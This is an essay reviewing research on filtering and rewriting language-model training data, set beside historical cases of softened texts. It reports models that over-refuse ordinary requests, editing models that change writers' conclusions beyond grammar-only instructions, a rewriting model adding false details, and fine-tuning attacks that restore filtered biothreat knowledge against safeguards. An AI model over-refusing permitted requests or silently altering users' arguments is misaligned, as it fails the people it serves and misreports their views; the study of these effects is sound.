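When token filtering and document filtering made a model equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at biology. Replacing tokens with placeholders also removed far more medical knowledge than document filtering did. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models did about as well as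 guessing, while their scores in other subjects barely changed.

The false statements these models made about medicine are more troubling than the gaps in their knowledge. Asked common health questions, they usually gave an answer even when they lacked the knowledge. One explained that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria", and another answered fluently that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. A reader of the cut *Othello* may be puzzled by Brabantio's anger and look for the reason. A language model, however, produces likely words whether or not it has learned the facts, so cutting text from its corpus can lead it to make false statements.

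The method of cutting made a surprising difference when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to separate words it was trained on from words it was not, which is simpler than judging whether a request is harmful.

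### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Rudeness differs from medicine because insulting someone takes no special knowledge. The model that Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on everything. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea more directly by adding toxic text to a clean corpus and measuring how easily they could make the finished model polite.

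The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The researchers trained models of about one billion parameters, two on each mixture, with 0 to 25% toxic text in steps of five percentage points. Every model received the same amount of clean text. They then gave each model 3,000 prompts about minority groups from the ToxiGen collection and used an automatic service to score the toxicity of the answers from 0 to 100.

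They tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Another, steering, finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes those numbers away from it as the model writes. They also tried fine-tuning on good examples, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The results below are for clean text and a corpus with 10% toxic text. Lower scores are better.

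| Method of correction | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on clean text. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, though only slightly after ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text was toxic, and it rose at higher proportions.

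Steering a model's internals makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Li and colleagues measured this as a loss, where lower is better. Strong steering gave the 4chan model a toxicity score of 2.6 but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, and the 4chan model was still less toxic on that comparison. Under medium steering it had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while the clean model under strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8.

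Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores ideas. A model has to represent more features of text than it has internal dimensions, so the features share space. If each feature *i* has a direction *v*<sub>i</sub> of length one, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other feature:

*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|

Entanglement ranges from 0, when a feature has its own direction, to 1, when it completely shares a direction with another feature. Suppressing an entangled feature also disturbs the features that share its direction. In a toy model that represented twelve patterns in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on few examples of abuse may entangle it with harmless concepts, and a developer then cannot suppress one without damaging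 the other.

Results from the larger models give this account some support. Simple classifiers using the models' internal numbers recognized toxic text more accurately when the training corpus included 4chan, although the average gain was only about one percentage point. Even these models were small, trained on at most 26 billion tokens. 4chan also differs from C4 in slang and format as well as in malice, so a comparison with an equally informal but friendly forum would be needed to show whether the toxicity itself helped. The experiment did not include rewritten toxic text, so it cannot show whether a classroom version of an insult teaches a model as much about insults as the original does.

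### Removing dangerous technical knowledge

The strongest evidence for cutting comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Because fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, it tests whether a model that had never read the relevant science would be harder to retrain for harmful use.

The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used the same rule in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a second program that assessed the whole text. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens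 each, with and without filtering. They tested the models on questions about viruses and laboratory methods, as a proxy for knowledge that is actually dangerous.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on those questions and about as well on other subjects. To simulate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of science that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened the protections added after training.

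A filtered model could still make full use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had not learned. No defense they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. A determined attacker with money could easily train on 300 million tokens, although collecting good documents on a truly dangerous subject would be harder than running the training.

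The test scores may not show all the harmless knowledge that filtering removes. In the final stage, the strong filter removed 9.4% of the documents, while the version with a second look removed 5.0% because the second program cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they acknowledge that the loss may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not cover. For example, a history of an epidemic could easily contain two of the listed terms and be removed, and a high school biology test would not show that it was missing.

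The researchers also had a language model rewrite the biological documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and added these versions to the final stage of training. This was no better at keeping the knowledge out of the model than filtering alone. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them the vocabulary and helped them guess.

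### Why both results can be true

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and *Deep Ignorance* seem to give opposite advice, but they measure different things. The first measures a tendency, how often a model is abusive, while the second measures whether a model knows certain facts. *Deep Ignorance* itself proposes this explanation, after testing the models from *Safety Pretraining* and finding that filtering had not made them consistently harder to corrupt.

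The explanation is plausible because a model learns the two things from different sources. Any model that has learned English already has the words for an insult, so removing the worst forums mostly removes examples from which it could learn what abuse looks like. The details of how a virus spreads between mammals, by contrast, appear in few documents, and a model cannot work them out from general reading. Rathi and Radford reach a similar view from their refusal experiment: a model can recognize a medical question by its unfamiliar words, but an abusive sentence is made of familiar ones.

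O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, and the studies differ in more than their subject. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had about seven times as many parameters as Li's and were trained on more than twenty times as much text. A proper test would add and remove both kinds of text in the training data of otherwise identical models, then measure abuse and technical knowledge in each.

Some documents also fall on both sides of the distinction. An account of how a swindler won an old man's trust teaches readers both how to use the method and how to recognize it. Iago's speeches and much of the history of propaganda do the same. A model trained without such accounts may be less able to help with a fraud, but also less able to warn the victim. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious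 disease. Similarly, a model trained without accounts of fraud might recognize that a question is about swindling but be unable to tell the swindler from the victim.

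## What is lost when words are softened

A softened passage is complete and usually reads smoothly, so readers have less reason to suspect a change than they would with a clumsy cut. The effect of the change depends on how much the milder word differs from the original in both meaning and harshness.

### "Slave" in *Huckleberry Finn*

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, first published in the mid-1880s, is set in the 1840s. Its narrator, a white boy from Missouri, runs away from his violent father and travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. The characters constantly use a racial slur for Black people. In 2011, NewSouth Books, a small Alabama publisher, issued the novel together with *Tom Sawyer* in an edition that replaced the slur with "slave" throughout. The editor, the Twain scholar Alan Gribben, counted 219 uses of the slur in *Huckleberry Finn*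 and nine in *Tom Sawyer*.

Gribben told Publishers Weekly (2011) that he had long made the same substitution when reading aloud. After he gave talks at Alabama libraries, local teachers told him they would love to teach the novels but felt they no longer could. He believed that without a softened edition, those schools would not teach Twain at all. In his introduction, quoted in Visual Thesaurus' *Life on the Mississippi (Improved)*, he calls "slave" "closest in meaning and implication" to the slur and concedes that the text loses "some of the caustic sting".

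For much of the book the substitution is accurate, because most of the Black characters are enslaved. It fails in the tirade by Huck's father, Pap. Pap is drunk and furious about a visitor from Ohio, a well-dressed professor of mixed race who speaks several languages and can vote at home. The man is free, but the NewSouth text reads, "There was a free slave there from Ohio". A few lines later, Pap demands to know why nobody has put the man up for auction. In the original this is monstrous, since Pap wants to sell a free man because of his race. Calling the man a "slave" makes the demand sound ordinary, because slaves were routinely sold in Missouri.

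The edition keeps the word "free", the vote and the description of the man's skin, so an attentive reader can still work out the truth, but the noun is now misleading. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog objected that using "slave" here also denies that free-born people of color existed at the time.

Replacing the slur with "slave" also changes how the characters come across. Orin Hargraves, the lexicographer who wrote the Visual Thesaurus column, points out that Pap now seems considerate enough to avoid an offensive word, when he would surely use only the slur. In the original, Jim uses the same word without contempt, as the ordinary term for a Black person in his dialect. Because "slave" replaces both the insult and the neutral description, a reader can no longer compare them.

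Twain also used the word "slave", for a legal condition. Near the end of the novel, Tom Sawyer reveals that Jim's owner has freed him in her will, and protests that Jim "ain't no slave". The will changed Jim's legal status, but the contempt in the slur does not depend on his legal status. Twain published the book about twenty years after abolition, for readers who lived with that contempt every day. Replacing the slur with "slave" makes racism look like a part of slavery that ended when slavery did.

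Other Twain scholars objected mainly to the loss of realism. Thomas Wortham compared Gribben to Bowdler and told Publishers Weekly that such an edition would not prompt children to ask why a boy like Huck talks this way. Haven (2011) collected further replies in *The n-word controversy*. Shelley Fisher Fishkin of Stanford argued that a writer who wants to expose a racist society has to show racists "speaking as they would speak". The novelist Francine Prose denied that the two words were synonyms but was almost inclined to accept the change if it kept the book in schools.

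Stephen Railton, who edited a rival edition that keeps Twain's wording, considers the portrayal of Black characters a problem whatever words the book uses, according to the University of Virginia's *What's new about Mark Twain's "Adventures of Huckleberry Finn"?* In the last chapters, for example, the boys turn Jim's escape into an elaborate game although he is already free, and replacing a noun doesn't change that.

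Gribben answered his critics in Independent Publisher's *Huck Finn and Tom Sawyer Go Back to School*. He saw no logic in the charge that the word "slave" hides the condition of enslaved people, and he is right about that, because the edition still shows slavery plainly. But it obscures racism toward people who were not enslaved. His case is strongest for classroom use. One teacher wrote to him that the slur "becomes the focus" of any lesson on the book. The commentator Boyce Watkins, quoted in MPR News' *Another take on the Twain debate* (2011), said that as a Black teenager he would not have enjoyed hearing a teacher repeat it 219 times in front of white classmates.

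That reason doesn't apply to training text, because no pupil has to read it. A developer who softens the novel for a model has to justify the change by its effect on what the model later writes.

### Roald Dahl's children's books

In 2023, Puffin Books and the Roald Dahl Story Company set off an international dispute by revising Dahl's children's books with help from Inclusive Minds, an inclusion consultancy. Unlike Gribben, who applied one rule throughout, the publisher made many separate decisions. *Publisher Edits Roald Dahl's Books To Remove Potentially Offensive Language* (All That's Interesting) lists some of them, and *Roald Dahl rewritten* (Derby, 2023), a hostile opinion piece, mentions others. The table sorts six changes by what they affect.

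| Book | Earlier text | 2023 text | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | Augustus Gloop is "enormously fat" | He is "enormous" | Tone |
| *James and the Giant Peach* | One character is "terrifically fat" and "tremendously flabby" | The description is gone | Characterization |
| *The Twits* | Mrs. Twit is "fearfully ugly" | She no longer is | Characterization |
| *Fantastic Mr Fox* | The tractors are black | The text gives no color | Stated fact |
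| *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* | The Oompa-Loompas, Willy Wonka's factory workers, are men | They are people of either sex | Stated fact |
| *Matilda* | Matilda reads Joseph Conrad and Rudyard Kipling | She reads Jane Austen and John Steinbeck | Stated fact |

The change to Gloop's description loses the least. A child still learns that he is very large, though not exactly in what way, and the narrator sounds less scornful. Mrs. Twit's ugliness matters more to her story, because Dahl explains that years of ugly thoughts have gradually shown on her face. Without "fearfully ugly", the book illustrates its moral less well.

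The tractors are an odd case, because "black" described a machine and insulted nobody. In the edited text, they are still "murderous, brutal-looking monsters". The editors may have disliked the association of blackness with menace, but a program that searches for listed words would make the same edit without any such reason.

In Dahl's *Matilda*, the heroine imagines going to sea with Conrad and to India with Kipling, while in the revised edition she visits country estates with Austen and California with Steinbeck. Neither version of the passage contains a rude word, and both are equally cheerful, so a check for tone would find nothing wrong. But anyone who uses the revised passage as evidence of what Dahl thought a clever child should read will be wrong.

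Dahl's own revision of the Oompa-Loompas is the best argument for changing a book. In the 1964 edition of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, they were African "pygmies" whom Wonka smuggled out in packing cases with air holes. According to The Conversation, the NAACP, an American civil rights organization, objected to the portrayal, and Dahl agreed to change it. The blog Tolkien and Fantasy found that he revised three significant passages in 1973, all about the Oompa-Loompas. A comparison with a 2011 copy, also in The Conversation, shows that their skin changed from "almost black" to "rosy-white" and their home from Africa to "Loompaland".

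Dahl later said of his critics, in an interview quoted by the website Roald Dahl Fans, "I found myself sympathizing with them". He heard their objection, came to share it, and could write a replacement that was as much his as the original. The free-speech organization FIRE argues that this makes his revision hardly comparable to the changes Puffin made after his death.

Even a revision by the author can leave the underlying problem. In Tes' *Top academic warns of 'subtle racism' in Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, Philip Nel, a scholar of children's literature, says that the new skin color "makes the racism less obvious". The story still presents people who are happiest as servants. A filter for offensive descriptions would be more likely to pass the later version, and a model trained on it could still learn the idea Nel objects to.

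### What language models do to a writer's voice

Gribben and Puffin's editors chose which words to change, but language models often change far more than they are asked to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied this by watching people write with a model's help and by having models edit essays that people had already written.

In the writing experiment, 100 Americans wrote essays answering "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers chose 55 of them at random and let them use GPT-4o-mini as much or as little as they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate a large part of their text. Another model then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral.

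The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people who had no access to a model. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

The experiment does not prove that the model caused the neutrality. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let it write the essay.

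The editing experiment avoids this problem because the writers had stated their opinions before any model was involved. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Experts had commented on each draft, and the students had revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

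To compare the revisions, the researchers converted every draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while all three models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, to an area where no student's essay had been. The shift persisted when the models were told to make minimal edits.

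One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, then concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". GPT-5-mini, allowed to change more in another essay, dropped most of a paragraph's arguments against the cars and called continued investment "the responsible course".

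The models also made the prose less personal. In general revisions they used 40 to 60% fewer pronouns and 57 to 90% more adjectives, while the students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Both positive and negative words became more common, so the essays did not simply become blander. The essays about cars drifted toward approval of the technology rather than neutrality, so the direction of the shift probably depends on the subject.

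Embeddings reflect style as well as opinion, so part of the shared shift may be in style rather than argument. The examples show that arguments did change, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and do not say how often conclusions changed.

Still, these conditions made it easier to preserve the author's writing than corpus rewriting would. Each model had one short essay, an expert's comments and, in some cases, an explicit instruction to leave the content alone, and nobody asked for a safer text. Models from three companies nonetheless shifted the essays in the same direction, so dividing the rewriting among several companies' models may not preserve variety.

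### How well detoxification keeps the meaning

Detoxification means rewriting abusive text as mild text with the same meaning. Researchers developed it mainly for online comments, but *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) applies it to training data. The main difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that strong controls can damage the meaning while weak ones can leave subtle abuse in place.

In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off on 671 abusive sentences. One program judged whether each rewrite was still toxic, and another scored, out of 100, how closely it kept the original meaning.

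| Who or what rewrote the sentences | Judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| DetoxLLM, an earlier system | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| YOPO, an earlier system | 82.3% | 89.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, shown five examples | 66.3% | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained by Yu and colleagues | 96.0% | 82.4 |

DetoxLLM removed nearly all the toxicity but kept much less of the meaning than YOPO, which left more of the toxicity in. Llama 3.1-8B, which Maini and colleagues used to write their replacement pages, did poorly when given only examples. It refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences, and these refusals count as failures in the non-toxic column. Its other rewrites were no closer to the originals than DetoxLLM's.

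Training for the task helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a small set of good rewrites. They then had it produce several versions of each sentence and rewarded the ones that scored well on both mildness and similarity. For the final comparison they combined three measures, averaged over all *n* sentences:

*J* = (1/*n*) Σ (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

A rewrite that is still toxic or ungrammatical scores zero, however close it is to the original. The trained model scored 69.6, compared with 65.4 for the human writers.

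That does not mean it preserved people's claims better than people did, because the similarity score compares embeddings, and two sentences can be close in subject while asserting different things. In one of the example answers in the prompt that Yu and colleagues used for the five-example test, a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant rapists more readily than married gay people becomes "The church is full of unrighteous people". The rewrite replaces an accusation that an institution has a double standard with a general insult to its members, so a historian reading it could not tell what the argument was about.

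In another example, a speaker tells "native trashing racists" to stop drawing "unproven conclusions about us". The mild version mentions "some racists" on "a judging spree", which removes the hint that the speaker is Native and the objection that the conclusions are unproven. The same prompt includes instructions to remove "politically sensitive material" and preserve "the original viewpoint", but it is impossible to do both when the viewpoint is political.

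Human judges might catch what a similarity score misses. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare two rewrites of each of 60 texts. For one rewrite, a model was given a list of the harmful words and told to change only those. For the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. The judges preferred the full rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow edit for 15, with no clear winner for six.

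People who chose the narrow edit most often said the full rewrite changed too much, and people who chose the full rewrite most often said the narrow edit left too much harm. NewSouth's Twain is a narrow edit because it changes the noun but keeps Pap's hatred. The classroom scripts in safety pretraining are full rewrites.

The result depended heavily on how abusive the text was. For the 30 texts that Park had classed as strongly abusive, the narrow edit led by only 14 to 13. For the 30 milder ones, the full rewrite won 26 to 1. Park assigned the classes without independent checks and warns against treating them as a general scale. The judges chose whichever message they found more appropriate. That test suits a comment section, but someone who wants a record of how people argued might choose differently.

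Automatic scoring leaves the same choice to the developer. Park combined the two aims in a formula:

*Q* = *λ* × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − *λ*) × (similarity to the original)

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1. On 30 of the texts, the narrow edit won 86.7% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23.3% when only toxicity counted. When a developer reports that one method scored best, that result depends partly on the weight they chose.

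*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) found almost no loss of meaning after detoxification. It used a program that judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, and the program's accuracy changed by only 0.007. But the test compares the sentences in each pair with each other rather than with their originals, so a pair still matches if detoxification removes the same accusation from both sentences.

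*LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes using a model to build a collection of detoxified hate speech, concedes that some toxic texts have no non-toxic version with the same meaning. This is to be expected of insults, since most of what they convey is contempt. It is therefore useful that *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) also checks whether the emotional tone has shifted, for instance from hostile to polite. A rewrite that kept the topic but turned an enemy into a courteous critic would fail this check.

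### Insult, irony and period speech

Register is the kind of language that suits a speaker and an occasion, such as a sermon, a legal contract or a quarrel in a bar. A paraphrase can keep every fact and still lose the information that register carries. Under the rubric Maini and colleagues used, a single "damn" gives a page a score of 1, which is enough to send it for rewriting, so the loss would extend well beyond hate speech.

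A model needs examples of abuse to recognize it. Users may ask whether a message from a colleague is hostile, and companies use models to moderate comments. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, credit this ability to broad training text and later fine-tuning. In their test, the base version of Llama 3.1-8B wrongly called 53.2% of harmless sentences toxic, while the fine-tuned version did so for only 1.1%. Neither missed any toxic sentences. Much of the ability evidently comes from fine-tuning, which might make up for a softened corpus. But Li and colleagues found that text from 4chan slightly improved a model's internal recognition of toxicity, which suggests that toxic text in the corpus still helps. No published experiment seems to compare models trained on original and softened versions of the same abuse.

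Irony is harder to protect, because an ironic sentence often looks objectionable by itself. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck invents a steamboat accident, and Tom's Aunt Sally asks whether anybody was hurt. He says no, then adds that it killed a Black man, using a slur for him. She calls this lucky, "because sometimes people do get hurt". Twain is satirizing two kindly people who do not count the dead man as a person. A rewriting model that had to make every sentence safe out of context would probably have Aunt Sally express regret. She would then be a decent woman reacting to an accident, and a model trained on the passage would have one fewer example of a narrator whose author disagrees with him.

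Small spelling differences can matter as much in period speech. Fishkin (2026) argues in *Can Literature Come to the Rescue When History Is Under Siege?* that Twain worked hard to distinguish Jim's speech from that of minstrel shows, in which white performers with blackened faces mocked Black people. Minstrel characters said "ribber" and "gib", while Jim says "river" and "give". In the passage where Jim grieves over hitting his daughter before he knew she was deaf, Twain changed "nuvver" to "never" in the manuscript and wrote beside Jim's words, "This expression shall not be changed".

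A program that converts all dialect to standard English would also change the minstrel's "ribber" to "river." The mockery and Twain's contrasting portrait would then look alike, and a model trained on the rewritten pages could not learn the difference from them.

Unlike Twain's wording, which survives in many copies, ordinary people's speech often survives in a single transcript. Fishkin quotes Emma Knight, who had been enslaved in Missouri and recalled that her father was sold "'cause de master wanted money to buy something for de house". A rewriting model could accurately report that enslavers sold people to pay for household goods, but Knight's sentence also shows how she spoke about her father's sale, giving the reason without comment.

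## How rewriting changes facts

Gribben wanted a less offensive word for the professor from Ohio and called a free man "a free slave" as a result. Editors who change a text because of its values rarely intend to change its facts. But the acceptable word usually means something slightly different from the original, and most readers see only the new word.

One way to check whether a paraphrase is faithful is to see whether it and the original imply each other. Softened sentences often fail this check because they follow from the original but don't imply it. For example, "she owns a tiger" implies "she owns an animal", but someone who read only the second sentence couldn't tell that the animal was a tiger, and most readers would picture a dog.

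### A textbook caption about "workers"

In 2015, a ninth-grader near Houston sent his mother, Roni Dean-Burren, a photo of a page in his McGraw-Hill geography textbook. The Los Angeles Times' *Publisher apologizes for textbook calling slaves ‘workers’* (2015) reported that a map caption on the page, in a section about immigration, said the Atlantic slave trade had brought "millions of workers from Africa to the southern United States" to work on plantations. Dean-Burren posted the page online, and the publisher apologized within days.

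Enslaved people did work, so "workers" is accurate but incomplete. But workers normally accept a job and get paid, and immigrants normally decide to move, so the caption could lead pupils to believe the same of enslaved people. The phrase "slave trade" in the same sentence gave an attentive pupil grounds to object, as this one did, but the surrounding text was less helpful. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas' Controversial Social Studies Textbooks Under Fire Again* (2015), Dean-Burren pointed out that the section described indentured servants "who worked for little or no pay" but gave no such description of the slaves' conditions. A pupil comparing the two groups could easily conclude that the servants were treated worse.

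The caption's number is also wrong. PBS's *How Many Slaves Landed in the U.S.?* gives estimates from a database of slave voyages: ships took 12.5 million Africans toward the Americas, 10.7 million survived the crossing, and only about 388,000 of those landed directly in North America. Others came by way of the Caribbean, but far too few to bring the total to "millions". McGraw-Hill promised a new caption describing a forced migration and slave labor, but did not mention the number in its announcement, and neither newspaper questioned the number.

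It is unclear whether anyone softened the caption on purpose. Dean-Burren suspected that somebody had, but acknowledged that the cause might be a lack of diverse reviewers. The Dallas Observer found the same wording in editions sold outside Texas and no evidence that McGraw-Hill had written it to please Texas officials. Nobody has produced an earlier draft with the word "slaves", so the caption may never have been edited.

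The case is better evidence of how easily such a sentence passes review. The publisher had many people check the book, the state board approved it, and the public could comment. The Texas Freedom Network, the board's most persistent critic, had its own reviewers, but in the geography books they read only the sections on climate change and religion. About a quarter of the state's 1,200 school districts used the book. McGraw-Hill could correct the digital version immediately, but The Texas Tribune reported that the next print run was about a decade away.

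### "Invasion" and "advance" in Japan

Japanese schools may use only textbooks that have passed government screening. In late June 1982, the country's main newspapers reported that the Ministry of Education had made a publisher change how a high school history textbook described the Japanese army's actions in northern China. The publisher had supposedly replaced *shinryaku*, meaning "invasion" or "aggression", with *shinshutsu*, "advance". China and South Korea protested formally that summer, and the dispute became a diplomatic crisis.

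The newspapers were wrong about that book. Its publisher had made no such change in that year's screening. The reporters covering the ministry had divided the textbooks among themselves and shared their notes, so one reporter's mistake appeared in almost every paper. In September, the *Sankei* newspaper apologized to its readers, and the *Asahi* published an explanation.

But the broader charge was true. Ministry officials had for years urged publishers not to call Japan's conduct in China an "invasion", and some publishers had complied in earlier editions. Much of this advice was not binding, so other publishers had kept the word. In the 1982 screening, "advance" did replace "invasion" in a passage about Southeast Asia. The government promised that August to correct the textbooks, and in November it added a rule that textbooks must treat modern history with consideration for neighboring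 countries.

The ministry's defenders still cite the false report as if its error disproved the whole complaint. The reporters could have avoided the error by comparing the submitted text with the approved one. Anyone who accuses an AI developer of rewriting history will need to compare the original training text with the rewritten version, and usually only the developer has either.

Like "workers", the new word is accurate but incomplete. An invading army does advance, but "advance" leaves out the border it crossed and the resistance of the people on the other side. Japanese speakers also use *shinshutsu* when a company enters a new market. A pupil who knew only the softened account could reasonably wonder why the Chinese were still angry.

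### Anne Frank in German

Anne Frank wrote her diary in Dutch while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. Anneliese Schütz, a family friend and fellow refugee from Germany, translated it for the first German edition in 1950. In *Translation, Rewriting, and the Manipulation of Literary Fame* (1992), the translation scholar André Lefevere compared her version with the Dutch and found that she had repeatedly softened remarks about Germans.

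The first comes from a set of mock house rules for the hiding place. In Dutch, the residents must speak softly and may use any civilized language, and therefore no German. In Schütz's version, they may use any civilized language, but softly. This removes both the ban on German and the joke, which was sharper because nearly everyone in the hiding place had come from Germany. German readers would assume that the rules allowed German, which they would certainly count as a civilized language.

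In the second passage, from October 1942, Anne writes that there is no greater enmity in the world than between Germans and Jews. Schütz wrote "between these Germans and the Jews". The word "these" turns a statement about a whole people into one about the Nazis and their helpers. The cut in New York's exam instead broadened Isaac Bashevis Singer's claim, changing "most Jewish women" to "most women". A one-word edit can change the scope of a claim and still read naturally.

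Anne's father, Otto Frank, defended "these Germans". He argued that Anne had not judged all Germans alike and that the family had had good German friends even then. He knew her far better than any critic does, and the German sentence may well be closer to her considered opinion. It may also be fairer to Germans. But a diary is evidence of what its author wrote on a particular day. Just before the sentence in question, Anne recalls that she was German herself until Hitler took away the family's nationality. She had reason to write in anger, and readers of the German text could not know that she had written about Germans in general.

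Schütz had a commercial motive too. She later told the magazine *Der Spiegel*, in effect, that a book meant to sell in Germany should not insult Germans. The translation did sell, and it gave many Germans their first account of the persecution written by a victim. It remained the standard German version for about four decades, until Mirjam Pressler's translation restored the harsher wording.

### The Duluth postcard

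Maini and colleagues demonstrate their rewriting method by printing a web page beside the start of its new version. The page contains a photo caption identifying a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by website clutter such as image counts and an invitation to sign in. In the new version, a child asks a parent about a picture. The prompt for such rewrites instructs the model to keep as much knowledge as possible, so the caption is a good test of whether it does. The table compares the caption with the new version claim by claim.

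| What the caption states | What the printed part of the rewrite has |
|---|---|
| The picture is a postcard | "a picture of a postcard" |
| It shows lynchings | "They were called lynchings", with no definition |
| They happened in Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| They happened in 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| There were three victims | "some people" |
| The victims were Black | Not stated, though the parent mentions racism |
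| Two are still hanging and the third is on the ground | "some people hanging from trees" |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Nothing |

The rewrite keeps the first two claims. It omits the place, the year, the number and race of the victims, the position of the third body and the souvenir trade, or makes them too vague to recover. In their place, the model added a sympathetic family conversation in which a parent calls the picture sad and the issue "very complex", explains that lynching is "often connected to racism", and reminds the child that everyone deserves kindness.

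The rewrite removes clutter and names racism as a cause, which the caption didn't do, although the website had filed the picture under lynchings, massacres and race riots. But the printed lines never say outright that anyone died. They say the perpetrators did "very hurtful things", which is how a parent might describe name-calling. The word "lynchings" tells an adult that people were killed, but the child in the conversation has evidently never heard it. The parent also speaks of "people who are different from us", which makes the family sound white and the Black victims outsiders in an account of their own murder.

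The missing souvenirs may be the worst loss. MinnPost's *On June 15, 1920, a Duluth mob lynched three black men* (2019) describes how the crowd lit the bodies with car headlights and dozens of white men stood smiling for the photograph, which then sold as a postcard. The federal government had banned such cards from the mail in 1908, but people still bought them in 1920. These sales are strong evidence that many people were proud of what the mob had done, or at least entertained by it. The parent calls the picture "a reminder of a time" when people were cruel, which it may be to a family today, but its buyers wanted a keepsake.

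The trees are false. The mob killed Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie at a light pole. The Duluth Herald's *Infuriated Mob Takes Three Negroes from Police Station* (1920), printed the next day, mentions the pole in its headline, and the Minnesota Historical Society places it at the corner of First Street and Second Avenue East, one block from the jail. According to MinnPost, Clayton's was the body that fell or was cut down, which matches the caption's third victim on the ground.

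Mistakenly calling the light pole a tree removes a small piece of evidence of how public the murders were. A reader who pictures a tree will probably also picture a rural place, perhaps in the South, and perhaps a few men acting in secret. The murders actually happened on a street corner in a northern city, in front of an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 people, while the police were under orders not to use their guns.

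The caption doesn't mention what the men were hanging from. A child describing a picture has to include some detail, and for a model trained on many accounts of lynching, trees would be the most likely one. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, the error is particularly bad for history, because the model replaced an unusual case with the typical one and any other rewriting model would tend to do the same.

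One wrong sentence would do little harm if the corpus also contained good accounts of the Duluth lynchings. But almost any honest account of them would score above 0 on the safety rubric, so the newspaper report, the historical society's page and the MinnPost article would all go to the same rewriting model or be used to generate refusals.

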